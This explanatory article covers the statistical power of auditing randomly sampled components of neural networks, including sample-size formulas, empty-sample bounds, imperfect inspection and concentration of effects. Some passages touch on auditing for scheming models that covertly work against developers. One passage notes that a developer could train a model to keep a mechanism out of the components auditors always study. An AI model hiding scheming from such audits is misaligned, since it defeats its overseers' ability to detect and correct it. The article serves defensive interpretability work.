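# Statistical power of auditing randomly sampled components inside neural networks

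## Components, behaviours and the claims an audit makes

A neural network is a large mathematical function whose internal numbers, called parameters, are set by training on data. Nobody writes the rules it ends up following, so researchers have to look inside it to learn how it produces an output. In the field of mechanistic interpretability, they do this by dividing the network into components, which are parts they can inspect or alter one at a time, and working out what each one does.

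Large networks have too many components for anyone to study them all, so an auditor may instead study a random sample and generalise to the whole model. The statistical power of such an audit is the probability that it detects a property the model has. Power depends on the sample size, on how many of the model's components take part in the behaviour being audited (the relevant components), and on whether the auditor would recognise a relevant component in the sample.

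### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. At every position in the sequence it holds a list of numbers, and a stack of layers updates that list step by step. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe this running list as a shared channel, the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back in. Leaving aside some rescaling, the stream after layer L is a plain sum:

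stream after layer L = token embedding + everything the attention heads and MLPs of layers 1 to L have added

The embedding is the list of numbers a token starts with. Because the residual stream is a sum, researchers can remove one term, run the rest of the model and see what changes.

Layers consist of attention heads and MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons). A head moves information between positions in the text by assigning weights to the positions and copying over a weighted mix of their contents. An MLP works on each position separately and consists of neurons. Each neuron reduces the stream to a single number, its activation, which determines how strongly the neuron pushes the stream in one fixed direction.

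Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. To get cleaner units to study, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), on recorded activity from the network being studied. The SAE describes each pattern of activity as a combination of a few directions from a long learned list, and each direction counts as a feature. One feature might respond to mentions of Texas. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) reports 425,984 features in one set of these lists for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model with 26 layers. These features come from training the SAE, and the list may be incomplete.

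The auditor has to choose a sampling frame, the list of components to draw from. Heads, neurons and SAE features give three frames for the same model, and a share or probability that holds in one frame may not hold in another.

### Altering a component and measuring the effect

A competent model should continue "The key to the cabinet" with "is" and "The keys to the cabinet" with "are". *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) traces this behaviour in pythia-1b, a small open model with 16 layers, each containing 8 heads and 8,192 neurons. The output measure is the logarithm of the ratio of the right verb's probability to the wrong verb's, averaged over many sentence pairs of this form. It is 3.48 for the intact model, which means the right verb is typically about 32 times more likely than the wrong one.

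They used manual and algorithmic methods to narrow the search to 18 neurons and one attention head, then altered these 19 components in two ways.

The first was ablation, which removes a component's contribution. Yao and colleagues replaced the activity of all 19 with its average over a set of similar sentences. The measure fell from 3.48 to 0.76, a 78% drop that left the right verb only about twice as likely as the wrong one.

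The second was activation patching, which replaces a component's activity on one input with its activity on another. The model processed "The key to the cabinet", but with the 19 components set to the values they take on "The keys to the cabinet". The measure fell from 3.48 to −2.29, which means the model now favoured the plural verb by about ten to one. Swapping the entire sentence would have moved the measure to −3.48, so patching the 19 components produced 83% of the full change.

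These percentages depend on what the researcher puts in the component's place. Setting its activity to zero is simplest, but zero is an arbitrary value and can push the model into states it never otherwise enters. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that replacing the activity with its average deletes only the information that varies across the chosen inputs. In the cabinet example, this removes the difference between singular and plural but keeps anything common to all the sentences, such as the fact that a verb comes next. The direction of a patch matters too. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), disturbing a component in a working run shows whether it was necessary, and restoring it in a disturbed run shows whether it was sufficient.

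A circuit is a set of components, with their connections, that researchers credit with carrying out a behaviour. The usual test of a proposed circuit is its faithfulness, and it works from the opposite side: ablate everything outside the circuit and see how much of the behaviour survives. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, define it as

faithfulness = (circuit alone − everything ablated) / (whole model − everything ablated)

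where each term is the value of the output measure. Suppose the whole model scores 4 on verb agreement, the fully ablated model 0 and the circuit by itself 3.6. Faithfulness is then 0.9. Arora and colleagues pair it with completeness, which puts the score of the model *without* the circuit into the same formula and should come out near zero. On a benchmark of verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized open model, they came close to perfect on both with about 200 neurons, counting the same neuron at two positions in the text as two.

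### Why anyone would sample

Counting components that way means that testing all of them takes a great deal of compute. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for Chinchilla 70B, a large model from Google DeepMind, on a single prompt of 1,024 tokens. Patching each combination takes a separate run of the model, and averaging the effects over many prompts multiplies the number of runs. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate all the effects in a few passes, but it misses some of the large ones.

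Human attention is even scarcer. When Anthropic introduced its circuit-tracing method in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), it reported that people needed a few hours to understand the circuit behind one prompt of a few dozen words. Even at ten minutes per feature, a person would need about 35 working years to read through the Gemma list above.

Language models can label features much faster than people can. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) estimates that having a language model explain one feature and grade the explanation costs about 2.4 cents, or roughly $10,000 for the whole Gemma list. An auditor who wants only machine-written labels therefore has little need to sample. But a label is weak evidence. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that SAE features from networks with random, untrained parameters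 often get explanation scores similar to those from trained ones. A feature can therefore be easy to describe even if it has nothing to do with anything the model learned. Sampling makes sense for careful human study and causal tests over many prompts, which an auditor has to ration.

### Greenblatt's random-part standard

Random draws also guard against researchers choosing which components to show. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt uses them in his standard for the whole field of mechanistic interpretability, which he says will have succeeded when someone can divide a model into parts, pick one at random and almost always reach a very good understanding of it in isolation. By "very good" he means that the explanation should account for 90% of the optimisation that training applied to the part. Roughly, a model rebuilt from such explanations should perform like one trained with 90%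 of the computing power. Greenblatt expects the explanations for a trillion-parameter model to fill at least 200,000 pages, and researchers would still have to combine them into an account they could use to answer questions such as whether the model is deceiving its developers.

The standard responds to Greenblatt's complaint that published explanations concern heavily hand-picked parts and do badly even on those. He objects that replacing a part with its explanation typically makes the model perform worse than far smaller models. He would take merely acceptable results on randomly selected parts as a sign that the field was much closer to its goal, even if getting them took enormous labour.

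*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) also warns that cherry-picked results cannot demonstrate an understanding of a neuron. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the research paper behind Anthropic's announcement, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) report that their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they call the cases they present "a biased sample".

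Researchers disagree more about how much of a model's performance an explanation must recover. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023), a written dialogue between Greenblatt, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda and two others, the sceptical side argued for something like 99%. They roughly estimated that an explanation recovering less than 98% of GPT-4's performance on web text would leave a model no better than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, so whatever makes the stronger model dangerous could lie entirely in the unexplained part. The other side replied that models are probably a big stack of dull heuristics in which 99% is out of reach, and that the difference between the two models may lie in a few crucial places that researchers could study directly.

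However, an auditor can draw components at random without adopting the 90% threshold, because an auditor usually wants to know only whether a component has a role in one particular behaviour, which is a narrower question than what the component does. Ambitions have narrowed elsewhere too. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the Google DeepMind team's shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to work that it can test on concrete tasks.

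### Five kinds of claim

An audit can end in five different kinds of claim, and a sample that is ample for one can be useless for another.

An existence claim is that some component, or some small set of components, does a given thing. Lindsey and colleagues make one about rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024. The first line of a couplet ended in "grab it". At the line break, before the model wrote the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". One confirmed case is enough to establish a claim like this, so the researchers could look wherever they liked and didn't need a random sample. The claim applies only to the cases they confirmed, and they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

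An absence claim is that no component or small set of components produces a given behaviour, and it is the claim a safety auditor would most like to make. Some researchers have hoped for "enumerative safety", which means listing every feature in a model and so ruling out one for deception. But the sceptics in the 2023 dialogue argued that scheming (covertly working against the developers while appearing cooperative) could sit in the components nobody has explained. How far an audit can exclude scheming depends on how the auditor sampled and on the fraction of components in which it would be identifiable. An absence claim therefore needs either the complete list or a large random sample, and in both cases a figure for sensitivity, the probability that inspection recognises a relevant component once it is sampled.

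Prevalence is the share of components in the sampling frame that are relevant, or more loosely the share that have some property. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) claims that of 129 features that passed a statistical test of relevance to a task, at most 10% are false positives. (Strictly, methods of this type bound the expected share over repeated use, so the share in any single list may be higher.) The claim covers only those 129 features, not the rest of the SAE's features. A simple random sample of 100 components is enough to estimate prevalence to within about ten percentage points, however long the list is, provided the sample is drawn from the list that the claim is about. It is easy to sample from a narrower list instead, as *ScopeSAE* (2026) shows. Its interpretability scores are averages over 100 features drawn uniformly at random from a pool that had already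 passed filters for activation strength and number of contexts. The averages describe that pool and could be well above the figure for all features.

A claim about a total, such as the 78% in the cabinet example, concerns how much of a behaviour a set of components accounts for. Yao and colleagues note that their circuit is not the complete mechanism, since a second head and some neurons at the preposition also carry part of the signal. Totals depend on the size of each effect as well as the number of components that have one. An estimate from a sample that misses a single dominant head can be badly wrong. In the cabinet example, ablating the dominant head alone removes 67% of the model's preference for the right verb. The auditor needs a sample that includes any dominant components, or good grounds for thinking there are none.

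A readability claim is that a layer carries information about some subject. The standard tool for testing it is a probe, a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read the information from the network's activity. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) used probes to find where a model represents various features, including whether a text is Python code, and found neurons, mostly in the middle layers, that seem to respond specifically to Python. A readability claim needs many labelled inputs, in this case some Python and some not, but may need only some of the layer's neurons. It commits the auditor to the least of any claim, because a probe can find information that the model never uses.

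### Sampling components and sampling inputs

A component audit investigates a finite list of parts inside one network, whereas an evaluator who samples inputs runs the whole network on prompts drawn at random from a practically endless supply and estimates how often some output occurs. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research nonprofit, works on the case where the output is very rare. The experiments in ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* used transformers of one, two and four layers and target outputs with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, on a budget of about 65,000 runs. Even for the most common targets, that many random inputs would produce less than one hit on average. The best methods sampled promising inputs more heavily and then corrected the estimate to account for this. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes a catastrophe that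 requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance. Finding it by random sampling would take around 10^18 inputs, while someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each probability separately and multiply them, using about three million inputs in all.

Every component audit also depends on a sample of inputs. Auditors average a component's effects over particular prompts, and they can describe an SAE feature only if some text activates it. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) notes that the choice of text corpus determines which features can be scored, which introduces a small selection bias. A feature that responds only to text outside the corpus is missing from the sampling frame, so the auditor cannot draw it.

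## The chance that a random sample contains a relevant component

When an auditor searches a random sample for relevant components, power is the probability that the sample contains at least one and that the auditor recognises it. In the simplest case, the auditor always recognises a relevant component, so power equals the probability that the sample contains at least one.

### The basic formula

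Let p be the prevalence of relevant components in the frame. One random draw misses with probability 1 − p. If the draws are independent, all n of them miss with probability (1 − p)^n, so

power = 1 − (1 − p)^n

At a prevalence of 1%, a random sample of 100 components contains one relevant component on average. Its power, the chance that it contains at least one, is only 63%, because some samples contain two or three and others contain none.

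Solving for n gives the sample size for a chosen power: n = ln(1 − power) / ln(1 − p), rounded up.

| Prevalence | Sample for 80% power | Sample for 95% power | Sample for 99% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16 | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 161 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 1,609 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The formula doesn't include the size of the model. *On Estimating the Size of a Statistical Audit* (Rivest, 2006), a note on how many precincts to recheck after an election, compares this to looking for black grains in well-mixed sand, where a handful is enough whether the sand fills a cup or a beach. Epidemiologists rely on the same fact. For a 2019 survey for African swine fever in Timor-Leste, *Use of Field Based Loop Mediated Isothermal Amplification (LAMP) Technology* calculates that 29 random samples from a population of 5,000 would give 95% power if a tenth of the animals were infected.

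The prevalence of relevant components may depend on the size of the model. If a behaviour needs three components, they make up 2% of a sampling frame of 150 components and 0.002% of a frame of 150,000.

The auditor also has to choose a value of p before sampling. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) review how vets try to show that a herd or country is free of a disease, and call this value the design prevalence. Vets set it so that the infection, if present, would affect at least that share of animals. Assuming such a minimum is often reasonable because infections spread. No comparable process forces a mechanism in a neural network to spread to more components, so an auditor who assumes a design prevalence of 1% has to justify the figure with evidence about how networks usually implement such behaviours.

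### Sampling from a finite list

The basic formula allows the auditor to draw the same component twice. In practice nobody studies a component twice, and the exact calculation takes this into account. Suppose the frame has N components, of which K are relevant. There are C(N, n) possible samples of size n, where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n things from N. Of these, C(N − K, n) avoid every relevant component. All samples are equally likely, so

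power = 1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)

This is the hypergeometric form. It never gives less power than the basic formula, because each irrelevant component drawn and set aside makes the next draw slightly more likely to find a relevant one. The difference is small unless the sample is a substantial part of the frame. In Rivest's running example, 10 of 400 precincts are corrupt, and the auditor must sample 119 precincts to reach 95% power under the basic formula but 103 under the hypergeometric form.

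When only one component is relevant, the formula simplifies. C(N − 1, n) / C(N, n) equals (N − n)/N, so

power = n/N

If only one component is relevant, an auditor has to study 95% of the frame to have a 95% chance of finding it. For the list of 425,984 Gemma features, that means studying 404,685, and a sample of 1,000 would have a power of about 0.2%. Rivest likewise acknowledges that an election auditor who wants to detect any fraud, however small, has to test everything in the worst case.

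### Thirty heads out of 144

GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, has 144 attention heads. Researchers have closely studied how it performs indirect-object identification, such as continuing "Anna and Tom went to the park, and Tom gave the ball to" with "Anna". *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports, from swapping the outputs of heads between prompts, that three heads together carry the answer on more than 90% of prompts and that no single head or pair does.

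Other heads may contribute something, but suppose that only these three count as relevant and that an auditor samples 30 of the 144. The probability that all three fall among the 114 heads left out is

114/144 × 113/143 × 112/142 = 0.493

so the auditor has about a 51% chance of hitting at least one. The probability of hitting all three is

30/144 × 29/143 × 28/142 = 0.008

or about 0.8%. Most of the successful samples contain exactly one of the three heads (40% of all samples), and about 10% contain two.

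An auditor who samples one of the three relevant heads can notice that the model has a mechanism for the task, which is enough to claim that one exists. Reconstructing the mechanism requires all three. A 95% chance of sampling at least one relevant head requires a sample of 91 heads, and a 95% chance of sampling all three requires 142, which is all but two of the heads in the model. Random sampling is therefore a poor way to reconstruct even a small circuit. Once the sample includes one relevant head, the auditor would do better to follow that head's connections than to keep sampling at random.

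### What an empty sample shows

Suppose the auditor studies n components and finds nothing relevant. The natural question is how high the prevalence could still be. A 95% upper bound is the largest p for which an empty sample would have at least a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is approximately

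p = 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 draws without a hit, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the prevalence is below about 1%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons for samples of more than 30, as a reminder that a run of operations without complications doesn't make the risk zero.

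The rule bounds the number of relevant components but not their importance, which gives an auditor of neural networks another reason for caution. In the GPT-2 example, if none of the 30 sampled heads is relevant, the exact calculation rules out 13 or more relevant heads among the 144. There could still be 12, and three are enough to do the task.

Much larger samples have the same problem. The dominant head in the cabinet example is one of 128 in pythia-1b, and an auditor who studied 100 of the 128 would miss it 22% of the time. After such a miss, the auditor could correctly exclude two or more relevant heads at 95% confidence and report a prevalence of at most 0.8%, but the one head that might remain would be the dominant one. A component can be decisive even when prevalence is low, so an auditor can't use the rule of three to claim that no relevant component exists without separate evidence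 that the behaviour needs many components.

The bound also differs from the probability that the mechanism is absent, which depends on a starting probability. Meletis and colleagues make this distinction for disease surveys, separating the chance that a survey detects an infection that is present from the chance that a population with a clean survey is free of it. Suppose the auditor initially thinks GPT-2 small is equally likely to have three relevant heads or none. A random sample of 30 heads is certain to contain no relevant heads if there are none, and has a 0.493 probability of containing none if there are three. By Bayes' rule, an empty sample lowers the probability of three relevant heads from 50% to 33%, so it is only weak evidence that the mechanism is absent.

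Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue for stating starting beliefs openly in cases like this. They warn that the 95% bound may look conservative but can lead to bad results when used in a later calculation or decision. The warning applies to anyone who multiplies 3/n by the number of components in the model and treats the result as an estimate of how many are relevant. However, auditors will start from different beliefs, especially about something as contested as deception, while they can all agree on 3/n. Reporting the sample size and the bound lets readers combine them with their own starting probability.

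### Imperfect inspection

So far the auditor has recognised every relevant component in the sample. Let s be the sensitivity of the inspection. A single draw now succeeds only if the component is relevant and the auditor recognises it, which has probability p × s. The formula becomes

power = 1 − (1 − ps)^n

Halving the sensitivity increases the required sample size as much as halving the prevalence does. At a prevalence of 1% and a sensitivity of 0.5, 95% power takes 598 components instead of 299. If the auditor finds no relevant components in n draws, the rule of three, adjusted for sensitivity s, gives an upper bound on prevalence of about 3/(ns). With 300 draws, the bound is 1% at perfect sensitivity, 2% at a sensitivity of 0.5 and 10% at a sensitivity of 0.1. If the auditor knows nothing about s, finding no relevant components gives no bound on prevalence. *Systematic reviews of adverse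 effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, likewise advises them to ask how thorough the search for harms was before drawing conclusions from a report that found none.

In a finite frame, imperfect inspection limits power even when the auditor studies every component. If misses are independent, the auditor still misses all K relevant components with probability (1 − s)^K. In the GPT-2 example, a sensitivity of 0.5 cuts the power of a 30-head sample from 51% to 28%, and studying all 144 heads would raise it only to 87.5%. The same limit applies to screening imported animals for disease. *Pooled samples and eDNA-based detection can facilitate the "clean trade" of aquatic animals* (Brunner, 2020) describes European Union rules on screening salamanders for a lethal fungus. At an assumed prevalence of 3% and a swab sensitivity of 0.8, the rules require testing every animal in any consignment of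 up to 62.

Drawing more components can make up for a method that sometimes misses relevant ones, but not for a method that misses all of them. If an auditor thinks it equally likely that the method recognises every relevant component of this kind or none, the average sensitivity is still 0.5, but the power can't exceed 50% however large the sample is. This is a realistic worry because some causes of low sensitivity, such as backup components that take over after an ablation, could affect a whole mechanism at once.

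An auditor can measure sensitivity by testing the method on components whose role is already known. If the method recognises all 30 of 30 known components, the rule of three gives a 95% lower bound on s of about 90%. This bound holds only for components like the known ones, which tend to be those that were easiest to find. The formula also assumes that the auditor checks every apparent hit thoroughly enough to discard false alarms.

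### An interval for a prevalence claim

Some audits estimate how common a property is rather than test whether it occurs at all. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) is one of the few that draw components uniformly at random from a stated sampling frame. Its components come from independent component analysis (ICA), which is older than sparse autoencoders and needs less computation. ICA searches for directions along which the distribution of a network's activity differs as much as possible from a bell curve.

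Liu and Han drew 50 components at random from each of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. Expert annotators then tried to describe what each component responds to, and tested their descriptions on new prompts. One component in GPT-2 Small, labeled "After", responded strongly to "after" in "I went outside to play after I finished my homework" but barely at all to "when" in its place.

The annotators found a usable label for 142 of the 150 components, or 95%. The usual 95% interval for a proportion (Wilson's version) runs from about 90% to 97%. This pools three separate frames, however, and a claim about one model has to rest on that model's 50 components:

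| Model | Components with a usable label | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 49 of 50 | 90% to over 99% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 48 of 50 | 87% to 99% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B Base | 45 of 50 | 79% to 96% |

The intervals are narrow enough to show that 50 random draws can give a useful estimate of how often a common property occurs, but they account only for sampling error. The 142 usable labels include seven in which the annotators had low confidence because the labels explained only part of the pattern. Counting only the 127 high-confidence labels lowers the estimate to 85%, with an interval from 78% to 90%, so the definition of "usable" matters more here than sampling error. A second expert checked those 127 labels with fresh prompts and judged 121 supported and 6 partly supported.

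Liu and Han call their labels "working hypotheses". The sampling frame also included only components on which the fitting procedure had converged, and the annotators labelled only the side of each component with the strongest response. The result is good evidence that people can describe most of these components, but it doesn't show whether any of them is relevant to a particular behaviour. Relevance is a separate property and is probably much less common.

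### Why the draw should be random

The power of a uniform random sample doesn't depend on where the relevant components are, because the hypergeometric formula uses only N, K and n. If three of GPT-2 small's 144 heads are relevant, a random sample of 30 has a 51% chance of including at least one of them, whichever three they are. An auditor could instead study a fixed list of 30 heads, such as the ones that look most interesting, but the list would have zero power if all three relevant heads were among the other 114.

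A uniform random draw of 30 heads has 51% power wherever the three relevant heads are, and no other way of choosing 30 heads can guarantee more. Every list of 30 heads contains at least one of the three in the same fraction of their possible positions, so any selection method, random or not, has an average power of 51% over those positions. A method that does better than 51% for some positions must therefore do worse for others.

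Random selection matters most when somebody may be trying to avoid detection. Rivest assumes an adversary who corrupts only as many precincts as it takes to swing the election. A developer who knew which heads the auditors always study could in principle train a model that keeps a mechanism out of them. Drawing the heads at random after training prevents this. It also stops auditors from choosing convenient cases, but only if they can't redraw until they like the sample. *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (Lindeman and Stark, 2012) describes an election audit in Merced County, California, that guarded against redrawing. The four people present each supplied two digits of the seed for a public random-number generator, which selected 198 of 7,120 ballots, and anyone could repeat the calculation.

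The draw has to be uniform over components for the guarantee to hold. Choosing a few layers at random and studying everything in them is more convenient, but the power then depends on location again. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads. A simple random sample of 36 heads has a 58% chance of hitting at least one of three relevant heads. Three whole layers also contain 36 heads, but the chance is only 25% if the three relevant heads share a layer, and 62% if they are in three different ones. Estimates of prevalence suffer as well. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, gives the standard correction, the design effect:

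D = 1 + (b − 1)ρ

where b is the number of units drawn from each cluster and ρ measures how alike units in the same cluster are. With b = 12 and ρ = 0.2, D is 3.2, so 36 heads from three layers are worth about 11 independent ones.

Random sampling guarantees only a small chance of finding a relevant component when there are few of them. If only one of 425,984 features is relevant, a 0.2% chance of finding it is too low to justify an audit. An auditor who knows something about where to look can do far better. A study by He and colleagues found its three heads among the 14 with the most influence on the task, whereas a random sample of 14 heads would contain all three about once in 1,300 tries. Meletis and colleagues recommend a similar approach to vets, called risk-based sampling, which concentrates tests on the animals most likely to be infected.

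The reply is strong against pure random sampling, but it depends on the ranking being right. Influence on a known task is easy to measure, but an auditor looking for deception may have no prompts that trigger it, and so no way to rank components. An auditor who can study 30 heads can also combine the two approaches. If the auditor picks the 15 most suspicious heads and draws the other 15 at random from the remaining 129, the worst-case power falls from 51% to 31%, but the auditor is certain to study the most likely places. This is usually a good trade for a mechanism that depends on few components, and the random half still offers some protection if the ranking is wrong.

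### Comparison with financial and election audits

Financial auditors and inventory inspectors use these formulas in what is called discovery sampling. *Using Ancillary Information to Reduce Sample Size in Discovery Sampling* describes auditors who inspect a sample to provide evidence that a large inventory meets set criteria. They expect to find no defects, and a single one often triggers action. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's guidance, *Presence/Absence Discovery Sampling*, applies the hypergeometric formula to surfaces divided into grid cells, any of which might be unacceptable.

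These auditors can usually say what share of defects they will tolerate. *Planning*, a textbook chapter on audit sampling, gives an example with 1,000 items and a tolerable misstatement of 3%. If the auditor expects no errors, sampling 94 items is enough for 95% assurance. The 3% comes from a judgement that smaller errors wouldn't matter to anyone who relies on the accounts. A component auditor can't assume the same about small shares of components, since 0.1% of a model's components may produce all of the behaviour.

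Risk-limiting election audits are a closer model for a claim of absence, because they start by assuming that something is wrong. *Conservative statistical post-election audits* (2008) uses the null hypothesis that the announced winner actually lost, since confirming a wrong result is worse than counting more ballots than necessary. Lindeman and Stark define the risk limit as the largest chance that the audit stops short of a full hand count when the outcome is wrong, whatever the cause. A component auditor could likewise presume that a dangerous mechanism exists until the sample makes that implausible.

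Election auditors, however, can use the margin of victory to calculate the minimum share of precincts or ballots that must be wrong if the reported winner actually lost. Rivest assumes that an adversary would change at most 20% of the votes in any precinct. Reversing a margin of 1% would then require tampering with at least 2.5% of precincts of equal size, or 10 out of 400, and the auditor can choose a sample large enough to be likely to include one of them. Wider margins require smaller samples. Barack Obama won 61.1% of the 13.7 million ballots cast in California in 2008, and Lindeman and Stark calculate that a random sample of about 97 ballots could have confirmed the result at a risk limit of 10%. For a winner with 52%, the expected number rises to 3,860. An auditor of neural networks has no such margin from which to calculate how many components a behaviour must involve.

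Election audits also depend on a complete list of ballots, called the manifest, which serves as the sampling frame. Lindeman and Stark warn that the risk limit may be wrong if the manifest is inaccurate. When a sample leaves the outcome in doubt, officials can count every ballot by hand and treat the result as the truth. A component auditor could examine all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, but not 425,984 features with the same care. Even a complete examination would be only as reliable as the method used to recognise a relevant component.

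## How concentration affects estimates of a total

Detecting a mechanism takes only one relevant component in the sample. Estimating the components' total contribution is harder, because that total depends on the size of every effect.

Suppose an auditor can measure the effect x of any component by ablating it, and wants to estimate T, the sum of x over all N components in the frame. The natural estimate from a simple random sample of n components is the sum of their effects multiplied by N/n. The auditor can also use this estimate to work out what share of the total a known circuit accounts for. If the circuit's effects add up to 40 and the estimated total is 100, its share is about 40%.

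### Two models with the same total

Two hypothetical models each have 1,000 components and a total effect of 100. In the diffuse model, every component contributes 0.1. In the concentrated model, five contribute 20 each and the other 995 contribute nothing.

The auditor samples 50 components from each. In the diffuse model their effects always add up to 5, and multiplying by 1,000/50 gives exactly 100. In the concentrated model the estimate depends on how many of the five large components are in the sample:

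| Large components in the sample | Probability | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.3% | 0 |
| 1 | 20.4% | 400 |
| 2 | 2.1% | 800 |
| 3 or more | 0.1% | 1,200 or more |

The estimator is unbiased because its average over all possible samples is 100, but no single sample can produce an estimate between 0 and 400. The auditor measured every sampled effect perfectly, so all of the error comes from which components were sampled.

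### Three measures of concentration

The simplest measure of concentration is the share of the total that the m largest components hold:

top-m share = (sum of the m largest effects) / T

The top five components hold 0.5% of the total in the diffuse model and 100% in the concentrated one. The top-five share ignores how effects vary among the top five or among the rest. Five effects of 20 have the same top-five share as one effect of 80 and four of 5, although missing the component with 80 would distort an estimate far more than missing one with 20.

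The Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of wealth, takes every effect into account. With the effects in order from smallest to largest, x₁ to x_N, it is

G = 1 − 2 × Σ (xᵢ/T) × (N − i + ½)/N

The Gini coefficient is 0 when all components have equal effects and close to 1 when one component accounts for the whole total. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, tested fifteen measures against six criteria, and only the Gini coefficient met them all. One criterion is that copying the whole population should leave the measure unchanged, and another is that adding members with no effect should raise it. It isn't clear that an auditor wants either property. If five of 1,000 components have equal effects and the rest have none, the coefficient is 0.995. It is also 0.995 for 50 of 10,000, but 50 components take much longer to study. Adding inert components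 to the sampling frame also raises the coefficient, even though the mechanism hasn't changed.

The third measure is the effective number of components:

k = (Σx)² / Σx²

If K components have equal effects and the rest have none, k equals K. So k is 1,000 in the diffuse model and 5 in the concentrated one, and inert components don't change it. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula, called the participation ratio, as a soft count of the dimensions that a network's activity occupies.

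A few large effects can dominate k and hide a long tail of small ones. Suppose one component in a lopsided model contributes half of the total and the other 999 share the rest equally, at about 0.05% each. The model's effective number is 4, although its four largest components account for just over half of the total. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind* (2026) notes that measures based on entropy are more sensitive to such tails. An entropy-based count for this model (e raised to the entropy of the shares) is about 63.

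The Gini coefficient has the opposite weakness. It is 0.50 for both the lopsided model and a half-active model in which 500 components contribute 0.2 each. The half-active model's effective number is 500.

All three measures require the effects of every component, but an auditor who samples knows only some of them. A value of k calculated from the sample alone can be too low, because it can never exceed the sample size. Chun and colleagues found a similar bias when they measured dimensions from a subset of neurons. By their approximation, activity with a true participation ratio of 200 would measure about 40 if a researcher recorded only 50 neurons, even with unlimited inputs. They correct the bias by averaging only over combinations of distinct neurons and inputs. This kind of correction is right on average, but an auditor can't use it to detect a large component that is missing from the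 sample.

### The error formula

Of the three measures, k is the one that determines how well a simple random sample estimates the total. For sampling without replacement, the variance of the estimate is

N² × (1/n − 1/N) × S²

where S² = Σ(x − T/N)² / (N − 1) measures how much the effects vary across the frame. Expanding the square gives Σ(x − T/N)² = Σx² − T²/N. By the definition of k, Σx² equals T²/k, so the sum is T² × (1/k − 1/N). Substituting this, dividing by T² and treating N − 1 as N gives

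squared relative error ≈ (N/k − 1) × (1/n − 1/N)

The first factor depends only on the model and is zero when all effects are equal. The second depends on the sample and reaches zero when the auditor studies every component. The square root of their product is the relative standard error, the typical size of the error as a share of the total.

For the concentrated model and a sample of 50, the formula gives 199 × 0.019 = 3.78. The square root of this is 1.94, so the typical error is 194% of the total. The typical error is 14% for the half-active model and 218% for the lopsided one, even though those two models have the same Gini coefficient.

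To bring the error in the concentrated model down to 10%, the auditor needs

199 × (1/n − 1/1,000) = 0.01

which gives n of about 952. Sampling offers almost no saving here, because a good estimate requires finding nearly all of the five large components. A sample of 952 contains all five about 78% of the time. The same precision takes 474 components if k is 100 and only 91 if k is 500.

When the sample and k are small compared with the frame, the squared error is roughly N/(kn). The auditor can expect kn/N effective components in the sample, and a 10% error requires about 100 of them. For the list of 425,984 Gemma features, achieving that error for a behaviour with an effective number of 1,000 would require a sample of about 38,600. The ratio k/N plays the same role here as prevalence does in detection.

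### Effects with opposite signs

Some components push towards an output and others push against it. Hurley and Rickard's measures use only the magnitudes of effects, and the effective number k is no longer a count of components when effects can cancel. For example, two components with effects of +30 and −20 sum to 10, and the formula gives k = 0.08.

Cancellation can be very large in practice. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, trained a model with the architecture of GPT-2 small and split the score of each predicted token into direct contributions from 46,080 components, each a neuron or one channel of an attention head. The contributions against the token typically added up to twenty times the net total. The number of components needed to reach 90% of the "total" therefore depended on what Oskin counted as the total:

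| Total used | Components that reach 90% of it |
|---|---|
| Net (positive minus negative) | 53 |
| Positive contributions only | 11,974 |
| Absolute values | 23,971 |

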